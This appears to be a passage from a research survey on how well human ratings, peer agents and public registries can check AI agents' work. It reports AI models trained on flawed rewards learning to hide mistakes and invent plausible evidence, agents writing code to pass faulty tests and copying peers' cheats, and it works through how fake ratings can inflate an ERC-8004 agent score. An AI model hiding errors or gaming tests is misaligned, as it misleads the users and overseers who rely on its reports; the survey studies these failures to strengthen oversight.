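| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

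The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. On the reading questions, where guessing would get half right, evaluators did only slightly better than chance before training, and with one of the reward models they did worse than chance afterwards. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

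The error rates count both correct answers that evaluators rejected and wrong answers they accepted. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the figures imply that about a third of the extra errors in the first row were rejections of correct answers. In programming, nearly all the extra errors were wrong programs that the students accepted.

The trained models became better at hiding mistakes. In the reading task they invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students gave up trying to follow the code and relied on tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

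The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The researchers also warn that spot checks may miss the problem, since the developers who do the checking can also be misled.

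These were small models, and the evaluators were short of time. An owner who uses a program for weeks will find bugs that a student misses in ten minutes. But that helps only if the owner rates the program after those weeks of use.

### Waiting for the result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to give raters hindsight during training. A shopping assistant described three products to a simulated customer, who decided whether to buy one. In ordinary training, the customer then rated the conversation. In the hindsight version, the system first simulated what happened next, for example revealing that the television the customer bought lacked the required 8K screen, and then asked for a rating.

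An immediate rating depends partly on what the customer expects to happen, which the assistant can influence by exaggerating. The hindsight method takes the outcome from a separate simulation that never sees the conversation, so exaggerating can't improve the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the assistant still gains nothing by distorting the simulation's errors.

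They then tested both assistants on 200 people. The utility score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the customer's requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest available price divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
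| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A platform that collected ratings at the end of the conversation would have had little reason to prefer the honest one.

This was an easy case for hindsight because the system could check each product's listed features to see whether the purchase was suitable. A bookkeeping simulator would need the correct tax rules. If it made the same mistake about equipment as the four agents, it would predict no trouble from the tax authority, and the hindsight rating would reward the mistake. People who bought nothing also learned nothing further, so an assistant might still avoid bad ratings by discouraging good purchases, much as the booking agent learned to talk users out of travelling.

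Waiting for real consequences helps a rater only if they make the mistake visible. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent a message Claude had written for them and soon regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But most people who had acted on false beliefs Claude had endorsed still held those beliefs.

### Showing raters the agent's work

If hidden steps cause bad ratings, showing raters those steps might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web, and its interface showed each action with explanations and screenshots.

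In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary was used with different tasks. But participants often accepted a wrong answer because the overall process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process while hiding mistakes in individual steps.

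The final study tested an improved checklist with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist and 73% with the ordinary display. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from accepting more of the correct ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the checklist, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

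The researchers had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. This kind of aid makes the agent's account easier to follow but does not make it more reliable.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses AI monitors to find decisions that a user ought to check, such as a change in how a program scores its results that leaves all the existing tests passing. A program first groups records of the agent's actions by activity and links each item to its source, and the monitor then reads the result. On 100 real coding sessions, organising the records this way improved seven of the eight monitors' scores for identifying the right decision, but the best score was only 0.52 out of 1. The user's later feedback helped to define which decisions counted, so the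 test could miss mistakes that users never noticed. It also didn't measure whether people who used the monitors gave better ratings.

### Questions a non-expert can answer

A client may not know whether to spread a laptop's cost over several years but can easily say whether they expect to use it for that long. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to planning a website. An agent divides the plan into a tree of small topics and asks the user to choose or rank options for each one, or to say that they don't know or don't care. It uses the answers to revise the remaining questions and finally writes a detailed list of requirements.

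With GPT-5, the finished list covered 67% of what the user wanted, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest relative gain, 54%, rising from 36% to 55%. But Gemini's list covered 46% when it wrote one without any conversation, so the method's relative gain over that was about 19%.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users who answered from a complete description of the website they wanted. Real clients rarely have such a description. Zhou and colleagues also tried the system with one real non-expert on ten cases, and the lists improved as the person answered more questions.

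They then trained the questioning agent without an expert, by penalising it whenever a simulated user replied "don't care". Coverage rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, and reached 55.9% when they added an expert's evaluation. The penalty encourages questions that interest the user, which may not be the ones that matter most. For example, a bookkeeping agent that doesn't know the rule for equipment has no reason to ask how long the client will keep the laptop. The method also establishes what the user wants before the work begins, so someone still has to judge afterwards whether the agent delivered it.

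### Will longer tasks make ratings clearer?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor expect agents to work longer before they return to the user. They expect this to make feedback rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. They don't report a test of this.

Judging an agent by the whole outcome may work when people can easily see that outcome. A traveller at the airport soon finds out whether the agent booked the flight. This approach could also stop some tricks from working. An agent that avoids risky edits by asking needless questions may look careful after ten minutes, but not if the feature is still missing at the end of the day.

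Wen and colleagues' results are a reason for doubt. Their students judged complete programs and could run them, but still accepted more wrong ones after the model was trained. Longer tasks also have more steps that the rater doesn't see. If a session grew from 59 actions to 590 and the agent still made four claims in its report, those claims could refer to less than 1% of what it did.

Rarer ratings would have to be much more accurate to be as useful for training. If a user rates the work every four hours instead of every ten minutes, the developer gets 1/24 as many ratings. Each rating would need about a fifth of the random error to keep the average as precise. Even then, one rating for four hours of work wouldn't show which of several hundred actions deserved credit or blame.

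Longer tasks will probably make ratings clearer when users soon run into the agent's failures, but make users easier to mislead when they don't. For example, a client who receives a full year's accounts can rate a complete outcome, but the total will look just as plausible to them if the agent put laptop purchases in the wrong category.

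## Do peers make independent errors?

A client who can't tell that an agent has put laptops in the wrong category could have several agents do the same bookkeeping and check where they disagree. This works only if the other agents don't make the same mistake. Agents may share mistakes because training rewarded them for agreeing, because different developers' models learned much the same things, or because the agents copy one another's work.

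### Training until every answer is the same

Training a model on its own majority votes can work well for a while and then fail suddenly. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems that were not in those collections. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When trained on either of two collections, it matched the best result from training on true answers. When trained on the third and hardest, which had about 17,000 problems, it achieved three-quarters of the improvement that true answers gave, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then became much worse.

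The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, so a developer who watched only the reward could have thought the model was improving. By then the model was writing essentially random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximizes a reward that measures only agreement, because an agent that always gives the same answer always matches the majority.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, rewarding sampled answers that matched the majority. The model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, and by step 846 it answered 0 to every question. Because all its samples agreed, they all earned the full reward. Asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also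 derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, and again answered 0.

The model could evidently still do some of the science, but the votes could no longer help it recover, because a unanimous vote gives it no training signal.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This explains collapse on a single question, but not why a model would answer 0 to everything, since 0 was surely not its most likely answer to most of the questions. That probably happens because the model uses the same weights for every question, so a convenient answer learned on some questions can spread to the rest.

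Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes mostly cancel out, but they trained for only 20 steps, with 256 questions per step. Shafayat and colleagues trained for hundreds of steps, with 16 questions per step. Wilson and colleagues estimate that, for their model, what correct answers have in common starts to dominate an update at about 40 to 50 questions per step. Small batches may therefore have contributed to the collapse, although neither group tested this.

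The size of the training set may matter too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy didn't collapse. The model settled on one answer to each problem, after which the votes provided no further training signal. They guess that a constant supply of new problems keeps rewarding agreement until the model finds a single answer that earns the reward on every problem. If so, the gains Zuo and colleagues got by training on small test sets are not good evidence about long training on large ones.

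### How much exploration prevents collapse

One remedy is to reward the model for varied answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how large that reward has to be. The paper uses *exploration* to mean anything in training that keeps a model's answers spread out.

In their simplest case, a question has $n$ possible answers, and the reward for each is the chance that another sample agrees with it. Exploration of strength $c$ pulls the model towards giving all $n$ answers equally often. The outcome depends on $c$:

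- If $c < \frac{1}{n}$, one answer almost always comes to dominate.
- If $c > \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$, the model always ends up giving every answer equally often.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.28. Suppose one answer starts with a share $M$ of the samples, less than half, and the other nine are equally common. Exploration then stops it from taking over if

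$$c > \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

An answer that starts with 20% of the samples requires $c$ above 0.18, and one that starts with 40% requires $c$ above 0.27. Prevention is therefore easiest early in training.

Developers more often use a bonus for rare answers. If $N$ of the $G$ samples give an answer, each of them receives an extra $-c\ln(N/G)$. Suppose seven of eight samples agree and one differs. The majority reward puts the seven ahead by 1. The bonus favours the odd one out by $c\,(\ln 8 - \ln \tfrac{8}{7}) = c\ln 7$, so the rare answer comes out ahead if

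$$c > \frac{1}{\ln 7} \approx 0.51.$$

This figure can triple if the developer adds the bonus after dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as the usual formula for the advantage does. The standard deviation is 0.33 in this example, so the division increases the majority's lead from 1 to about 3, and $c$ must exceed 1.55. For a model that still gives varied answers, the threshold is about 1.38.

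Hwang and Hwang tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Without a bonus, the model collapsed onto one answer for 66% to 79% of the problems where it hadn't nearly settled on one at the start. Adding a bonus with $c = 0.6$ before the division cut this to under 2%, but adding the same bonus after the division made almost no difference.

Preventing collapse had a drawback, though. The table shows accuracy with one answer per problem, the share of problems where at least one of 32 answers was right, and accuracy when a separate reward model chose among 32 answers.

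| | One answer | Any of 32 right | Chosen from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority votes | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority votes with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but removed nearly all the improvement in single answers. A developer with a decent way of choosing between answers would have done better without training the model. The problems were unusually hard for voting because Hwang and Hwang had picked them so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half.

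They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes which answers are more common. If most samples say that laptops are office supplies, exploration can keep the right answer from disappearing, but it can't make it more common than the wrong one. Only something that treats right and wrong answers differently can do that, such as a checker or the influence of other questions through shared weights, though their theory leaves out that influence.

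Raising the randomness of sampling changes how fast the model collapses but not whether it does. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model acts as exploration to some extent, but Zuo and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001, as did Shafayat and colleagues. By Hwang and Hwang's rough comparison, this is far too small to prevent collapse.

### Other safeguards

Shafayat and colleagues tried three other safeguards on the collection where their model had collapsed. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Another was to take the votes from a frozen copy of the original model, and the last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems.

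*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) rewords each question and uses the majority answer to one version as the target for the other. An alternative method takes the votes from a second copy of the model, which is updated slowly to follow the first. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) weights votes by the model's confidence and reduces the influence of questions on which its answers have become too uniform.

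| Safeguard | Correct answers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | for about 1% of problems | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Votes from a frozen copy | none | Stable, with accuracy similar to ordinary majority-vote training |
| Easiest third only | none, if chosen by the size of the majority | Still improving after three passes, and level with training on true answers to all the problems |
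| Reworded questions or slow copy | none | 51% and 53% on AMC, against 49% for majority votes and 54% for true answers |
| Confidence weights and uniformity penalty | none | 54% on average over three test sets, against 52% for majority votes and 79% for true answers |

The results come from different models and tests, so they don't show which safeguard is best. The 79% in the last row is an upper limit, because that model trained on the correct answers to the test questions.

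Early stopping is the easiest to justify because it relies on measuring accuracy, which is what eventually falls. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on several test sets peaked at about the same step, so a small sample was enough to find the peak. For a collection of 17,000 problems, a 1% sample would require about 170 checked answers.

The safeguards that work without known answers protect against sudden collapse better than against a mistake the model already makes. A frozen copy can't drift into answering 0 to everything, but it will keep voting to classify laptops as office supplies. Selecting questions by the size of the majority would keep every laptop in the training set, because the agents agree on them. Rewording the questions helps if the model's mistake depends on the wording. It also makes answering 0 to everything harder to learn, but a model that does this still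 earns the reward because it answers 0 to the reworded question too.

Preparing the model better beforehand may help more than adjusting the reward. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting worked reliably only for a model that had already had extra training in mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained nothing from majority voting until they trained it on worked reasoning. Training it on the final solutions to the same problems didn't help. They suggest that a model can improve if its reasoning really supports its answers, while other models just learn which answers earn rewards.

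### Different models, same mistakes

Using agents from several companies prevents a change in one model's training from affecting every voter at once, but the agents may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, because two models that are both right will agree anyway.

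On a leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture.

More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not make errors more independent. Strong models may share errors partly because they fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

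When one model judges another, the errors they share can look like accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The judges also underrated stronger models, much as majority voting ranks the fifth bookkeeper last.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of about 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. The models in both studies are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions,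 but voting provides no way to identify which one.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much information a panel of models really provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items for which 100 people had also given their opinions. Kohli took the human majority as the correct answer and computed the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of each pair of models. A panel of $k$ judges is then worth

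$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. If the errors are unrelated, $\bar\phi$ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If they always coincide, $\bar\phi$ is 1 and nine judges count as one. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

In Kohli's study, a panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli's simulation found that nine judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors were independent. When all nine real judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

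Some of these "errors" are differences of interpretation, because people often disagree about such sentences too. But the panel was again worth only about two votes when it picked the better of two answers, a task it usually got right.

The comparison with the best judge also somewhat understates the benefit of voting. The nine models averaged 67.5%, and the panel beat that average by 4.5 points. A client who doesn't know which agent is best would still gain from a vote, and identifying the best agent requires checking answers.

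Correlated errors also do less harm when the wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that several agents can then fail on the same hard problem without outvoting the few that solve it. But bookkeeping uses a short list of categories, so agents that misclassify an expense are much more likely to choose the same wrong category.

### Copies that think alike

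Agents that run on the same model can make very similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments with groups of its own Claude models. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, where agents were asked to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

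Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. But a platform that gives five copies of one model the same receipts and instructions comes close to the conditions in these experiments.

Anthropic tested whether agents can correct shared mistakes through discussion, by pointing out what the others missed. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something that the others didn't, and together these private facts made the other option clearly better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

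Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. If ties count as failures, four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, so most of the other models' groups did at best slightly better than chance. The task was easy, since a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups failed because agents kept decisive facts to themselves or gave in once the others seemed to agree.

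Anthropic points out that human groups make the same mistake. Each agent's first impression rests mostly on the same shared facts, so four matching votes provide little more evidence than one. The better Mythos 5 result suggests that stronger models may learn to pool what they know, but a single model is weak evidence of a trend.

Telling agents to trust one another more would make them easier for a lying peer to mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which scout was unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the weakest models fell to 62%. An agent has to listen to a lone peer with decisive evidence but ignore one that lies, and a general instruction to be more or less trusting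 can't achieve both.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can lose their independence by reading one another's work. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a test that no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent had to accept failure or report that the test was faulty. When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated.

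Other agents worked in teams with a shared record that listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for one of the newer GPT-5.6 models.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly all saw it marked as rejected, yet 34% cheated too. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

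Vaid thinks that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that they also learn a method from the record. The rejection results support the second explanation, because a rejected cheat gives no permission but still shows how to pass a test that honest code fails. In support of the first, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when merely told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that had only an empty record.

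Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, a team chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 64% to 21%. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In teams without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. A note that an honest agent left in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

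Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks marked any submission as accepted. On one of the two problems Vaid used in the networks, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

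The habit could also persist after the example was gone. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. This difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so switching to a new agent is an easy precaution.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat it could see and instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so copying isn't inevitable. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

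The highest rates come from a situation designed to tempt agents to cheat, in which honest work always failed. Rates will probably be lower where honest work can succeed. Most of the agents also ran on a single model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Even so, the results weaken the case for relying on agreement. Reading a shared file was enough to make these agents act alike, without any further training. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for duplicated text wouldn't have revealed that they got the idea from the same place.

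### What to measure before trusting a consensus

A designer can start by checking a sample of tasks and counting how often agents are wrong on the same task. Suppose two bookkeeping agents each get 20% of expenses wrong. Both will be wrong on about 4 of 100 expenses if their errors are unrelated, but on about 20 if they always make errors on the same expenses. Checking 100 expenses is enough to see this difference, far fewer than it takes to rank two good agents.

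The designer should compare agents' errors, not just their answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models gave as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations, because their verdicts varied together much more than chance would predict. But this method would count five models that were always right as one, because they would always agree. Kohli's calculation avoids this problem by correlating mistakes. The designer should also record whether agents that are wrong give the same wrong answer.

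These figures can also help save money. In Kohli's panel, five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22. Error correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so a few well-chosen agents may be better than many similar ones.

People are most likely to accept unanimous answers without looking, so these answers are worth checking separately. If a designer checks 150 randomly chosen unanimous answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate for such answers is probably below 2%. Even a few mistakes would be a reason to keep checking them routinely.

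A designer can test whether agents copy by giving the same tasks to some agents that see their peers' work and some that don't. If the first group agrees more without being right more often, the extra agreement is not evidence that their answers are correct. Collecting every answer before showing any of them prevents copying in that round, but it can't remove mistakes the agents already share. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings arrive before the system accepts anything.

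Developers need to plot agreement and accuracy separately while training agents. Yang, Xia and colleagues found that agreement rose much faster when models were trained on majority votes than when they were trained on true answers, and that accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit. Measuring accuracy requires some checked answers. In the crudest collapse, a model answers 0 to every question, and developers can detect this without checked answers by counting how many different final answers the model gives across different questions.

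Measurements of this kind soon go out of date because developers replace models every few months. If the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, the more accurate replacements will share even more of their remaining errors.

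## Who controls the ratings, and what do they gain?

Measurements of agents' errors help a client only if whoever publishes them is honest. Most clients will choose an agent by its public ratings, so the agent's owner gains if those ratings are too high.

A firm that builds a bookkeeping agent for its own accounts gains by marking the agent's mistakes, such as booking a laptop as office supplies, because the corrections improve the agent. If the firm then rents the agent to others, a public record of the same mistakes drives clients away. The firm does best by keeping honest ratings private for training and publishing flattering ones. A platform that trains its own agents on the published ratings is therefore training them on the flattering ones.

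Rivals and platforms also have something to gain. A rival benefits from false complaints, and a platform that earns a commission on every job has little reason to remove praise that brings in customers.

### An open registry for agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* so that clients could choose agents run by strangers without relying on one company's platform. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026. The standard describes separate registries for agents' identities, feedback and independent checks of their work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working copy of the registry for independent checks on the three blockchains they studied up to May 2026, so clients there had ratings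 but no independently checked results.

The rules for rating changed a good deal before the launch.

| | First draft, August 2025 | Later draft | Launched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rate | Clients the agent has authorised | Clients the agent has authorised | Anyone except the agent's owner and approved operators |
| Form of the rating | Optional number in a separate file | 0 to 100 | Any number, including negative ones |

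A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread argued for dropping authorisation because it discouraged feedback without stopping fake raters. The later draft, published by Ethereum, acknowledged that fake identities could still inflate an agent's reputation. An owner could authorise wallets it secretly controlled, since anyone can create as many of these blockchain accounts as they like. But authorisation did make it harder for a stranger to attack a rival's agent, and the launched version removes that protection.

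The system deliberately lets raters choose their own numbers, which, according to the cryptocurrency news site HODL FM, allows them to record things like uptime and revenue as well as opinions. Each record contains the agent's ID number, the rater's wallet address, the value and up to two tags that describe what the value measures. A link to a longer report with proof of payment is optional.

One advantage of this design over an ordinary review site is that a platform can't quietly hide complaints about a valuable customer. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that nobody can forge a rating from someone else's wallet without its key, or delete a rating once it is on the blockchain. Raters can withdraw their own ratings, but the withdrawal is public. The record proves which wallet posted a rating, but not whether the wallet's holder ever hired the agent.

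### From ratings to a score

The registry has no official score, so each website has to decide which ratings to count. QuickNode, a blockchain company, runs a public explorer that gives each agent a score from 0 to 100. QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* gives the calculation for blockchains without a registry of independent checks:

$$\text{score} = 0.588\,F + 0.235\,D + 0.176\,R.$$

$F$ is the average of the ratings that count, $D$ is the number of different raters as a percentage of the number of ratings, and $R$ is the percentage of ratings that nobody has withdrawn. QuickNode counts only ratings with approved tags and values between 0 and 100, to keep response times and revenue out of the average. If an agent has at least 20 ratings that are nearly identical (a standard deviation below 1), QuickNode divides their average by four, because fake ratings posted in bulk are often this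 similar. It also ignores an agent's ratings under a tag if that agent accounts for more than 30% of all ratings with the tag.

Applying the formula to four invented agents shows how these rules work. None of them has any withdrawn ratings or reaches the 30% limit.

| Ratings | $F$ | $D$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 real clients, five varied ratings each, averaging 90 | 90 | 20 | 75 |
| 20 new wallets, one rating of 100 each | 25 | 100 | 56 |
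| 20 new wallets, half rating 97 and half 100 | 98.5 | 100 | 99 |
| 19 new wallets, one rating of 100 each | 100 | 100 | 100 |

QuickNode calls $D$ "sybil resistance", after the Sybil attack, in which an attacker uses many false identities. $D$ does lower the score when one wallet posts hundreds of ratings. But it is highest when every wallet rates exactly once, which is easy to arrange with a supply of new wallets, and it penalises an agent whose clients keep coming back. The rule against identical ratings would also penalise an honest agent that 20 clients all rated 100.

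A rival could lower an agent's score by posting ratings and then withdrawing them. If an agent has 100 ratings and the rival posts and withdraws another 100, $R$ falls to 50 and the agent loses about nine points, even though the withdrawn ratings no longer count towards its average. QuickNode says it also penalises ratings from wallets with little history, which would help, but its published formula doesn't include this penalty.

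### How much of the feedback is real?

Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registry's launch to 13 May 2026. They flagged raters as probably coordinated when they could trace the first money in the raters' wallets to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
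| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flag can wrongly mark thousands of genuine customers if one company set up and first funded their wallets, and it can miss a careful cheat who funds each wallet separately. Xiong and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on who funded the wallets. They found that only 6.2% of Base raters had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that agents' clients commonly use. Some of the others may have paid another way or used free services, but it is hard to believe that most were customers.

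Not all of the flagged raters were selling praise. Among agents that also had ratings from others, removing the flagged raters' ratings lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues saw groups of wallets rate long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags. Some of this could be automated filler from people who didn't care which agents benefited.

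Individual records can be just as uninformative. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an agent on Ethereum rated 100 for privacy, with a comment that audited implementations of ERC-8004 increase confidence. The comment describes no task. QuickNode lists the same comment and score for a different agent on Base the day before, and again for that agent about eight minutes later, this time as a rating for being "helpful".

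More recent counts suggest that ratings are still sparse and concentrated among a few raters. By early December 2026, ASPERN, a commercial data site, had read 912,069 ratings and found that ten addresses wrote 34% of them. It also found that 92% of the 236,830 rated agents had exactly one rater. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis of Ethereum data up to June 2026, found that most feedback came from ordinary wallets rather than registered agents.

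When an agent has few ratings, one more can change its average a lot. If it has $n$ ratings with average $m$, a single rating can move the average to any target $\tau$ by taking the value

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm.$$

For example, an agent with 100 ratings averaging 60 would reach 90 with one rating of 3,090, which the registry allows. A website that accepts only values up to 100 prevents this. The attacker then needs

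$$k = n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau}$$

ratings of 100, rounded up, which is 300 in this example. On Base, those would cost about 81 cents. Most attacks are cheaper still, since Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent could pass 90 with one extra rating of 100.

One recommended change is to replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean. A median limits the effect of a single extreme rating, but it protects less against many fake raters. If all 100 honest ratings are below 90, 101 fake ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100. That is about a third as many as it took to raise the average to 90.

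The money at stake is small as well. Among the Base agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, so cheating could be profitable, but such small payments also mean that the registry has hardly been tested with valuable work. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether the false ratings had cost anyone money.

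### Limiting what fake identities can gain

One defence is to limit each person's influence instead of each wallet's. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping wallets by funding source or verified identity, capping each group's influence, and extending the ban on self-rating to the owner's whole group. This would stop the simplest attacks, but it would also give cheats a reason to hide where their money came from.

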